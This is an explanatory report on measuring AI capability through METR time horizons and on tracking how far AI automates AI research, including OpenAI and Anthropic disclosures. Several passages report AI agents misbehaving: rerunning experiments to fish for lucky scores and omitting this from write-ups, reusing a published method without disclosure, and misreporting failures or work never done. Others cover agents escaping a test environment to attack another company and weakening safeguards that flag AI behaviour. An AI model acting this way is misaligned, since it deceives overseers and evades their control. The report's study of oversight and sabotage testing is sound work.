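Unlike most real work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often post the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects that inference. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, because someone who knows a project well is much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code.

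Kwa and colleagues checked whether messy tasks would change the trend by scoring their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the AI works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. If that pattern holds generally, AI will become able to do messy tasks later than tidy ones of the same length, but will improve at them about as fast. However, the check covered models only up to early 2025, and even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

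In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's own use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, which is evidence against a constant delay.

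Naam's comparison has weaknesses. Its METR-style figures were converted from another capability index, not measured by METR, and four months is a short period for a trend. Critics have also suggested that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no AI could reach 80% on the whole set. The gap at 80% therefore does not reliably show the size of any delay, but it is good evidence that a horizon measured on tidy tasks does not carry over directly to a company's daily work.

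Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of employees. METR's November update included work that requires judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They did see improvement: a year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar" on such tasks, and newer ones such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar".

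The measurements also concentrate on software, and a labour ministry can infer little about nursing or law from even messy programming tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied its method to existing benchmarks in other fields. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

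METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, which suggests that the growth in software is not a fluke. This doesn't justify using the software figure for other fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most of the fast-moving fields have answers that a computer can check, which lets developers train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise cautions that the three measures on which it found acceleration were mostly in programming and mathematics.

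### Whether capability has a scale

Claiming that AI is improving exponentially, or that one release was a big step, requires a scale with equal units, such as Celsius for temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. Benchmark scores can usually rank models correctly, but a gain of five points may reflect a huge improvement at one end of a test and a trivial one at the other.

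Measuring tasks by the time they take people does not solve this problem, because doubling the time need not double the difficulty, or even add the same amount of difficulty at every length. METR's formula assumes that each doubling adds the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time. They found that the assumption was close to true over most of the range, but that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

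On METR's January estimates, the frontier time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, crossing most of the flat stretch. Some of the rapid doubling in those two years may therefore have required less improvement than the chart suggests. Horizons have since moved well past 30 minutes, so the flat stretch cannot explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours.

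Nguyen and Fithian's revised estimates predict success on unseen data better than METR's method does. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time beside every set of horizons. They do not dispute the exponential growth. The shape of the success curve seems to matter less than the shape of the difficulty scale. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and also tried a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. That curve ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar magnitude.

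Lewis's objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether AI's underlying ability is accelerating, because a change of scale can turn a straight line into a curve. But an official who wants to know whether AI can do a week's programming without help doesn't need an underlying scale. Hours of human work are the right unit for that question, provided that the test tasks resemble the work the official has in mind.

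### Running out of long tasks

A fitted curve is reliable only if the collection has tasks on both sides of the 50% point. When a model succeeds at almost everything, its horizon depends on a few long tasks. In the worked example, a handful of unusual tasks could raise the success rate on the 256-minute tasks from 23% to 33%, which would lift the horizon from 64 to 92 minutes.

METR ran into this limit quickly. Its *February 2026 progress report* described the enlarged collection as nearly saturated a month after its release. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In response, it added harder tasks in the November update, which extended the range enough to report a horizon of 27 hours. At the current rate, though, the horizon would double to 54 hours in less than four months, and a new 50-hour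 task may take longer than that to write, time and check.

The shortage matters most for safety decisions. If a model passes every task, evaluators can put a lower limit on its horizon but not an upper one. A regulator needs the upper limit to be assured that a model *cannot* do something.

Having few tasks in a given range of lengths also makes the measure easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original collection had few tasks lasting between two and four hours, that most of these were cybersecurity contests, and that their descriptions were public. A developer could raise its models' horizons by training on such contests. METR keeps the content of most tasks private and has since added many more, which makes gaming harder but not impossible.

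### Other measures of autonomy

Some alternatives still measure tasks by how long they take people, but change the standard of success. People also fail many of METR's tasks, so a fixed 50% success rate may be an odd standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the task length up to which an AI is as reliable as METR's human testers. That horizon has risen much more steeply than METR's, and the paper finds more support for faster-than-exponential growth. However, this measure depends even more on the limited human data, because it needs people's success rates as well as their times.

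The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score instead of measuring tasks by how long they take people. It can therefore draw on far more tasks than METR could feasibly time. The score is harder to interpret, as Nguyen and Fithian note, because an official can picture a 27-hour project but not a rise of a few points on an index.

The UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks, which Mythos Preview was the first model to complete, test autonomy in a single dangerous activity. The results don't need to be converted into hours, and they relate directly to a harm that governments want to prevent. But two scenarios in one field cannot support a general trend, and once models complete both, repeating them shows no further progress. Time horizons are therefore better for tracking overall AI progress, while simulated attacks are better for deciding whether a particular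 model needs stronger safeguards.

The institute has also made measurements by different bodies easier to compare. It develops Inspect, open-source software for running AI evaluations, which METR adopted in January 2026 in place of its own system. METR ran five models on the same tasks with both. The model o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old software and 78 on the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. All the new values fell within the earlier margins of error, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old system. Two evaluators can therefore get different results for the same model because they use different software, and sharing a tool removes that source of disagreement.

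### Reporting a time horizon to a policymaker

In February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported that, according to METR, AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. Seven months was METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, but its estimate for the years since 2023 was already 4.3 months. "Twice as good" was wrong for either period, because METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and nobody knows how much better an AI must be to complete a task twice as long.

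At the end of 2026, it would be more accurate to tell a minister: "On METR's newest tasks, which are mostly software work with checkable answers, the best public models succeed about half the time at jobs that take a skilled person up to 27 hours." These are working hours, so 27 hours is more than three full working days. Officials should also ask for the 80% horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. If the fivefold ratio between the two horizons in 2025 still held, the 80% horizon would be between five and six hours, suggesting that only much shorter tasks could be safely delegated.

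Analysts should report the estimate with its margin of error and the name of the task collection. When METR changes its tasks, they should compare models only within the same collection. Otherwise, GPT-5's time horizon will appear to have grown by 76 minutes when only the tasks changed. A growth rate should come with its starting year, and it may also help to state the rate per year. Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year, while doubling every seven months means growing a little over threefold. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* made this conversion for an earlier set of METR's results and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure still works out at tenfold.

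Ministers should also hear which models are missing from METR's chart. METR publishes time horizons for public models, but not for all of them. In May 2026 it had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A flat stretch on the chart may mean only that METR has not yet tested the newest models, and a company's most capable internal model may not appear.

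## Testing how much of AI research AI can do

AI research requires both programming and judging which programs are worth writing. A model that can do 27 hours of programming without help may still lack that judgment, so a government that wants early warning of automated AI research has to measure the two abilities separately.

### Five activities, unevenly tested

An AI research project usually starts with a question, such as whether a model can learn from its own mistakes. Researchers then design an experiment to answer it, write the code, run the experiment on a cluster of chips for hours or weeks, and interpret the results. After seeing the results, they often return to an earlier step.

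Writing code is by far the best-tested of these activities, because a program can check the answer. Some tests also cover running experiments, mostly in combination with coding. METR built RE-Bench, the set of seven machine-learning problems also used for its time horizons, to compare agents with human experts who have the same resources. If the agents do much worse, they probably can't automate the experts' work. Doing better wouldn't show that they can, because other people chose the problems and the test doesn't measure whether agents can find new ones.

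Few tests specifically measure how well AI designs experiments or interprets results, and even fewer measure how well it chooses research questions. As *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out, the evaluations that prompted talk of imminent self-improvement mostly cover narrow tasks with easily verifiable answers. The researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and had already asked for harder, more open-ended tests. In *When AI Builds AI*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judges existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research.

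Five activities are enough to show where tests are missing but too few to track automation closely. Economists who study automation usually work from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks. Its entry for computer and information research scientists starts with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) gives a more detailed list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle at a leading AI company. The category "Run" covers watching training runs and fixing problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service stable for customers. Epoch split a task in two whenever AI might plausibly automate the parts at very different times.

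An analyst can use such a list to see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers. Companies could also sort their records of AI use by task, or ask staff how much AI helps with each one. However, the list describes how people do research now. AI systems that share information directly may never need to write a memo summarising their findings, and progress could come from methods that don't resemble human research.

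### Defining degrees of automation

Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 according to how far it thought current AI automates it.

| Rating | Epoch AI's wording, slightly shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Not used, AI adds nothing" |
| 1 | "Marginal": "occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming, or polishing writeups", with no change in how the work happens or who does it |
| 2 | "Assists": "meaningful speed ups or improvements to parts of the task"; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
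| 3 | "Collaborates": AI does "large chunks under close human direction"; a human still makes the calls and stitches things together |
| 4 | "Leads": AI completes "most of the task end to end from a high-level ask"; a human supervises, corrects course and approves outputs |
| 5 | "Autonomous": "end to end with little or no human involvement" |

Epoch AI admits that the ratings are quite subjective. The step from 3 to 4 is probably the most important for a warning system, because that is when people stop directing the work and start supervising it. Two raters could easily disagree about whether it has happened. Counting how often a person intervenes in a task, and how often they accept the result unchanged, would give raters more objective evidence. Ratings that companies give themselves on such a scale call for the same caution.

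Averaging the ratings could also hide a task that still depends on people. Suppose AI fully automates 59 of 60 tasks (rated 5) and only assists with the last, choosing what to study (rated 2). The average rating is (59 × 5 + 2)/60 = 4.95, yet research might still stop if the people left.

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, starts from that possibility. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks how far output would fall if humans could no longer do any of the work. Let *h* be the share of output lost by removing the humans, and *a* the share lost by removing the AI. The milestones are then:

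- **Adequacy:** *h* < 100%. AI makes some progress alone, however slowly.
- **Parity:** *a* > *h*. Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** *h* < 0. Output would rise without the people.

Cotra applies each milestone to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, and so arrives at six.

The two losses needn't add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Without machinery, farm yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, so farming machines have not even reached adequacy. This dependence also means that AI can reach parity in AI research while people are still essential. If removing the AI cut output by 90% and removing the people cut it by 80%, AI would be past parity, although alone it would produce only a fifth of the normal output. Cotra's own definition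 of full automation is stricter, requiring that the leading company's progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25% if it dismissed its entire technical staff.

In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, and that without people it would stop within weeks. But Cotra would not have been shocked to learn otherwise, and expected adequacy within a couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. These milestones are clearer than a rating scale but harder to observe, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. But evaluators can run a small version of the experiment by giving agents a whole project and no human help.

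### Tests with a number to improve

The most impressive results come from tests in which the agent has a number to improve. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, a model has to make training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by an average of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52x in April 2026. An experienced human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

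This is strong evidence about optimising code, and the improvement within a year was very large. It doesn't mean that AI research goes 52 times faster, because the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and a research team spends only part of its time making code faster.

Anthropic also tried an open-ended experiment in safety research. AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. A result of this kind is a fraction:

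share recovered = (score achieved − starting score) / (target score − starting score).

The agents could choose their own methods, so the experiment tested more than coding. But they were given the fraction as their measure of success, which researchers normally have to choose for themselves.

A third Anthropic exercise comes closer to testing judgement. The company collected 129 moments in real research sessions when its staff had taken a poor detour, and asked models for the next step. Mythos Preview suggested the better one in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 six months earlier. These results are useful for comparing models with each other but not with people, because every case in the sample is one that a person got wrong. The exercise also doesn't measure how often the model would have led researchers astray when they were on the right path. Anthropic regards the critical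 bottleneck as what it calls "research taste", the ability to pick good problems and recognise dead ends early.

### Tests of whole projects

Epoch's InnovationEval, published in October 2026, tests whether an agent can do a research project from start to finish. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first round in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a method for *post-training*, the stage that refines a model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours on a GPU (the type of chip used for AI) and no internet access. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

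Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain over a strong existing baseline. Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier techniques, but it also slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not help at all.

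Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, knowing that chance would make some look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary randomly around an average, the best of ten runs of a useless method will typically beat that average by about 1.5 standard deviations. Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. A company that relied on such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agents save.

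Before Epoch finished its write-up, newer models came out that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Fable 5 could not match the published result even when Epoch gave it the paper.

InnovationEval has so far used one paper. A published paper is a demanding standard because it reports a success, and many human projects of the same size presumably fail. Achieving 15% of SDPO's gain therefore does not mean having 15% of an average researcher's ability. It would help to know what human teams achieve with the same 3,000 hours.

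Testing agents on unpublished papers avoids the problem of memorised answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' human authors then reviewed the agents' work, in what is called a *shadow evaluation*. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. According to R&D World, the agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and one reviewer found the methodological choices "bizarre". The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in their designs, struggled to abandon failing approaches, managed resources badly and drifted from their instructions. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the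 same ways.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. But a larger test in the sciences supports the same conclusion. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields from plasma physics to scientific machine learning. Scientists at American national laboratories supplied the research directions and the criteria for a good paper. None of the 135 papers met all the criteria, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

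Epoch has also tested AI on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, which tested six models on 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, one attempt and about as much context as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. No model passed the later round that Hong reported, either.

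Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every output if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which the code worked, but it limited the tested models' output to so short a length that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

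A slow rise in the average score could also produce a sudden rise in the share of outputs that need no correction. Suppose a task has ten criteria and an AI meets each one independently. If it has a 65% chance of meeting each criterion, about one output in 75 meets all ten. At 95%, about six in ten do. Real criteria are not independent, but the share of outputs that need no correction is still the figure to track, and it can stay near zero while the average score climbs.

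### Why the results diverge

AI does best when someone else has chosen the goal and a program can score each attempt. The code-speed test met both conditions. The shadow evaluations are consistent with this pattern, since the agents built everything but could not tell what would count as an answer. In Epoch's staff tasks, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work without a clear definition of success.

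InnovationEval fits this pattern less well, because its agents also had a score to improve, but their feedback was much worse. An agent can time a piece of code quickly and get nearly the same result when it repeats the test. To test a training method, it has to do a training run, and chance affects the score enough that rerunning the same method can look like progress. The resources each trial requires and the reliability of its result therefore seem to matter as much as having a score.

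Lack of ideas cannot be the whole explanation either, since models that knew about SDPO also fell short. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck. After a few bad results, Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works, which looks more like a failure to interpret experiments than to write code. Their conclusion may therefore be consistent with the shadow evaluations, in which agents did all the engineering.

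People disagree about how much these weaknesses limit progress. Anthropic argues, in the report covered by The Decoder, that new architectures are years apart and that most advances between them are incremental work of the kind Claude now does well. But the work that people still do limits the speedup. If they keep the activities that used to take 10% of research time, a project can become at most ten times faster, even if AI completes everything else instantly. If they keep 30%, the maximum is 3.3 times. A tenfold speedup would still be a drastic change, so AI could become a serious concern without choosing its own research questions. However, the limit depends on the activities that evaluators test least.

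### What a balanced set of tests would contain

Choosing questions is the hardest activity to test, partly because AI is a poor judge of research ideas. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists outside AI research rated AI-generated ideas, and automated judges agreed with them only weakly. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* found that small changes in the set-up can reverse an AI judge's verdict on novelty. Human judges are biased too, and the scientists in the first study favoured ideas that resembled their own. One way to avoid relying on either kind of judge is to have agents choose among experiments whose results exist but are not yet public, then check whether they picked the ones that worked.

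The table below suggests a test for each activity, drawing on the strengths and gaps of the existing ones.

| Activity | Test | Evidence of a real advance |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Agents and researchers rank the same proposed experiments before the results are public | Agents pick successful experiments as often as experienced researchers do |
| Designing experiments | Experts who don't know the author review plans by agents and people | Experts would fund the agents' plans without major changes |
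| Writing code | Large programming jobs with hidden checks | Already strong; track reliability and cost |
| Running experiments | Long training runs with a fixed budget and unexpected faults | Agents finish within budget and repair faults without help |
| Interpreting results | Data sets in which evaluators have planted errors like the faulty output limit | Agents find the error before they report a discovery |
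| Whole projects | Questions from new, unpublished papers, with a human team on the same budget | Reviewers accept the work, and it passes an integrity check |

Each test needs several runs, because independent runs of the same agent on the same task often level off at very different scores, and more computing doesn't close the gap (Papailiopoulos, 2026, *Fork-and-Flush*). In that paper, splitting an agent into parallel copies at intervals and continuing from the best one raised average scores by 66% over a single run with the same computing budget. Single attempts, like those in Epoch's staff test, can therefore understate what a model could do for a company that organises its agents well.

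A benchmark's scoring also needs testing. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) lists faults that audits keep finding in widely used agent benchmarks, including incomplete checking programs and test systems that agents can exploit. Its remedies include using control submissions to test whether the scoring works and reporting where an agent fails as well as its average score.

Evaluators should keep tasks that AI has already mastered. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps a benchmark difficult, but it also lowers the average score and removes the clearest examples of automation. A warning system should count these tasks and record the date when AI took over each one from people.

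## Reading AI companies' figures on their own automated research

Only the AI companies know which work their researchers hand over to AI, what the agents cost and how many of the agents' mistakes go undetected. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both began to publish some of this information. Their figures are large and growing fast, but most of them measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its activity figures suggest.

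### Fourteen things to measure

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for automated AI research. Some track how much of the work AI does, and others track *oversight*, meaning that people understand the research and exercise informed control over it. They ultimately care about the *oversight gap*, the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap, because agents produce more work to check and a company may employ fewer people to check it. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them constantly, whereas human staff would not accept constant monitoring.

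| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI's scores on AI research tasks<br>2. Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks<br>3. Share of staged sabotage attempts by AI that the company's oversight catches<br>4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or reward hacking<br>5. Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | 6. Staff views on their AI use and productivity<br>7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
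| Operational records | 8. How researchers spend their time<br>9. Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review<br>10. Incidents in which AI tried to subvert real research |
| Organisational figures | 11. Number of researchers and the spread of their performance<br>12. Computing by type of use<br>13. Computing's share of research spending (capital share)<br>14. Actions that AI may take with and without human approval |

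Many of these are lagging indicators, as Chan and colleagues admit. Headcount lags particularly far behind because people may become more valuable while AI still depends on them for a few activities. A company could therefore keep hiring researchers until shortly before it stopped needing them.

### Time, computing and money

How researchers spend their time is probably the most direct evidence of automation in daily work. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to classify what is on a researcher's screen, from debugging and designing experiments to prompting agents and reviewing their output. A team that used to write code and now mostly directs agents has clearly automated something. But the software can't measure concentration or record problem-solving away from the screen, and researchers also spend their time differently when a company changes its priorities. OpenAI's tally of contributions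 to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company linked the rise to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of an incident in July. Fortune (2026) reported that in that incident OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The employer would have to collect the data on researchers' time, and staff might object to the surveillance, but the company could share team averages without revealing much.

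Companies already track their computing closely because they must reserve hardware for large training runs months ahead. The category to watch is *internal inference*, the computing used to run finished models for the company's own staff, including its research agents. If internal inference grows faster than the computing that serves customers, automation is a more likely explanation than general growth. This comparison fails if efficiency changes, because a model that needs half as much computing per task lets researchers use twice as many agents with no change in the total.

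Figures for a single model's computing use can also mislead. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads it analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. From the Astra figure alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that the restrictions had more than halved the computing used for all these workloads.

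Few outsiders can see AI companies' data on their own automated research. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing power they used for their main training runs, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, perhaps with the figures combined into totals for the whole industry.

The capital share is easier to obtain, since finance departments already have the numbers:

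capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending.

Suppose a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so its capital share is 80%. If agents let it halve the $2 billion, the share rises to 89%. If its research doesn't change but computing becomes 50% more expensive, the share rises to 86%. A regulator could hardly tell these cases apart without knowing the price of computing. It would also need to know how much computing went to agents, because a larger training run raises the share too.

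### Decisions and defects

Deciding whether to launch a training run or release a model takes few working hours, so AI could take over these decisions with little effect on working hours or spending. Chan and colleagues propose surveying the people involved whenever a major decision comes up for approval. They would ask whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, and what oversight people exercised. Respondents may play down AI's part to protect their reputations, and the survey wouldn't measure whether the decision was good.

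OpenAI's records offer a partial substitute. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but this is only weakly reassuring because a one-page recommendation can commit a company to months of work. Answers to the survey would expose a company's strategy, so probably only auditors and a few officials would read them.

The defects metric comes closest to measuring the oversight gap itself. A company takes a random sample of AI-generated work, such as code changes, data analyses and logs of training runs. It records who reviewed each item, what was wrong with it and when someone noticed. The most worrying defects are those that escape review:

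escaped defects = outputs × defect rate × (1 − share caught in review).

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 code changes a month, 10% of them are defective, and reviewers catch 80% of the defective ones, missing 20. Later the agents make 8,000 changes a month and only 5% are defective, but the reviewers are busier and catch just 60% of those, missing 160. The company could truthfully report that its agents' code had improved and that reviewers still missed defects in 2% of changes, even though eight times as many defective changes reached its systems each month.

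Recent months will tend to show the fewest defects because people have had less time to find them, and a company that reviews less work will also find fewer. Staged sabotage attempts would help, since the company knows how many there were and can count how many its reviewers missed. Only the company, or an auditor with access to its code, could collect these figures, and they might embarrass the company. Companies do sometimes disclose damaging information, though. EconoTimes notes that in October OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

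### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The companies' disclosures overlap only partly with these 14 metrics. OpenAI followed its September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026. The second report also compares agent use with the cost of human labour, a measure close to a capital share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the share of the company's code written by AI, and The Decoder reports the staff survey behind Anthropic's productivity estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains how Anthropic defines research that Claude "led".

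| Company and date | Figure | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Running time of coding agents across the research organisation, in eight-hour units |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% success, up from 23% in March | Delegated tasks of an estimated two to four human hours that agents completed without human intervention |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% of code | Code merged into the company's codebase that Claude wrote |
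| Anthropic, March 2026 | Fourfold gain in output | Median estimate from 130 employees of the boost from Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% of research work "led" by Claude, up from under 1% in February | Tasks, weighted by human working time, that Claude mostly completes from a broad request under supervision |

News coverage often omits these definitions. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, a TechRadar article (Udinmwen, 2026), reported in its summary that agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". OpenAI had estimated that agents complete 25% of such tasks *without human intervention*, so the other 75% include tasks that agents completed with some help.

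Anthropic's test of whether models could improve on a researcher's poor choice of next step was also misreported. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described the first result, 51%, as how often Claude "matched the human's judgment", but matching the researcher's poor choice would have been a failure in that test.

### More agents and more code

An agent workday is eight hours of agent running time. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per researcher per day means 24.8 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. By its November report, the average was 5.7, or nearly two agents around the clock. An agent that spends all night on a failed approach adds as much to this figure as one that spends the night making a discovery, and a slow agent adds more than a fast one doing the same task. OpenAI also counts everyone in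 its research organisation as a researcher, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

Spending figures have similar problems. OpenAI valued the median researcher's daily use of agents at more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the value rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. OpenAI based these values on the prices it charges outside customers, so they don't measure its own costs. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said part of the increase could come from more expensive models and changes in how agents behave. TechRadar described researchers as "burning up to $23,000 a day", but a tenth of them exceeded that amount, and nobody was billed for it.

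Activity would also rise if agents became cheaper to run, because people would start using them for jobs that weren't worth the cost before. OpenAI's figures for other departments show that volume alone is a poor measure of work done. OpenAI found that among active users in research, the median agent output, measured in tokens (short pieces of text), was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. In the legal department it was 13 times higher, but it's implausible that OpenAI's lawyers were doing 13 times as much legal work.

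Anthropic's figures on code need the same care. The number of lines each engineer merged per day was steady from 2021 to 2024, then rose, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times its level before coding agents. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Claude may use more lines than a person would for the same function, or write tests and small tools that nobody would have written by hand. Anthropic also judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its engineers' in late 2025.

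Claude's share of the code can rise even if people write as much as ever. If engineers still write 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, its share is 80%. If total output grew eightfold and Claude wrote 80% of it, people would be writing 1.6 times as much code as before (8 × 0.2). At that growth, Claude's share would have to exceed 87.5% for people to be writing less than before. So the 80% figure doesn't establish that Claude has replaced any human coding, although one employee told the company they had written no code for about five months.

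### Which tasks people hand over

OpenAI's 46% figure is more informative than running time or lines of code because it measures whether agents finish real work. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. The figure's main weakness is that it depends on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI cautioned that these may have changed, so the rise from 23% is not necessarily due to better agents.

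This effect could be large. OpenAI estimated that, between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 40% of jobs would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%, even if the agents had not improved at either. Some shift towards monitoring probably happened, since OpenAI's September report lists it among the uses that had grown notably since January. However, if researchers give better agents harder problems of the same length, the success rate will underestimate the improvement.

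The rate of unassisted success also depends on how often researchers choose to intervene. In the six months to July, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. Someone running four agents at once has less time to interrupt each one. Some of those agents would have succeeded without help, so unassisted success can rise just because researchers are busier. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its September analysis. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but it would be 40% if all the unclear tasks had failed.

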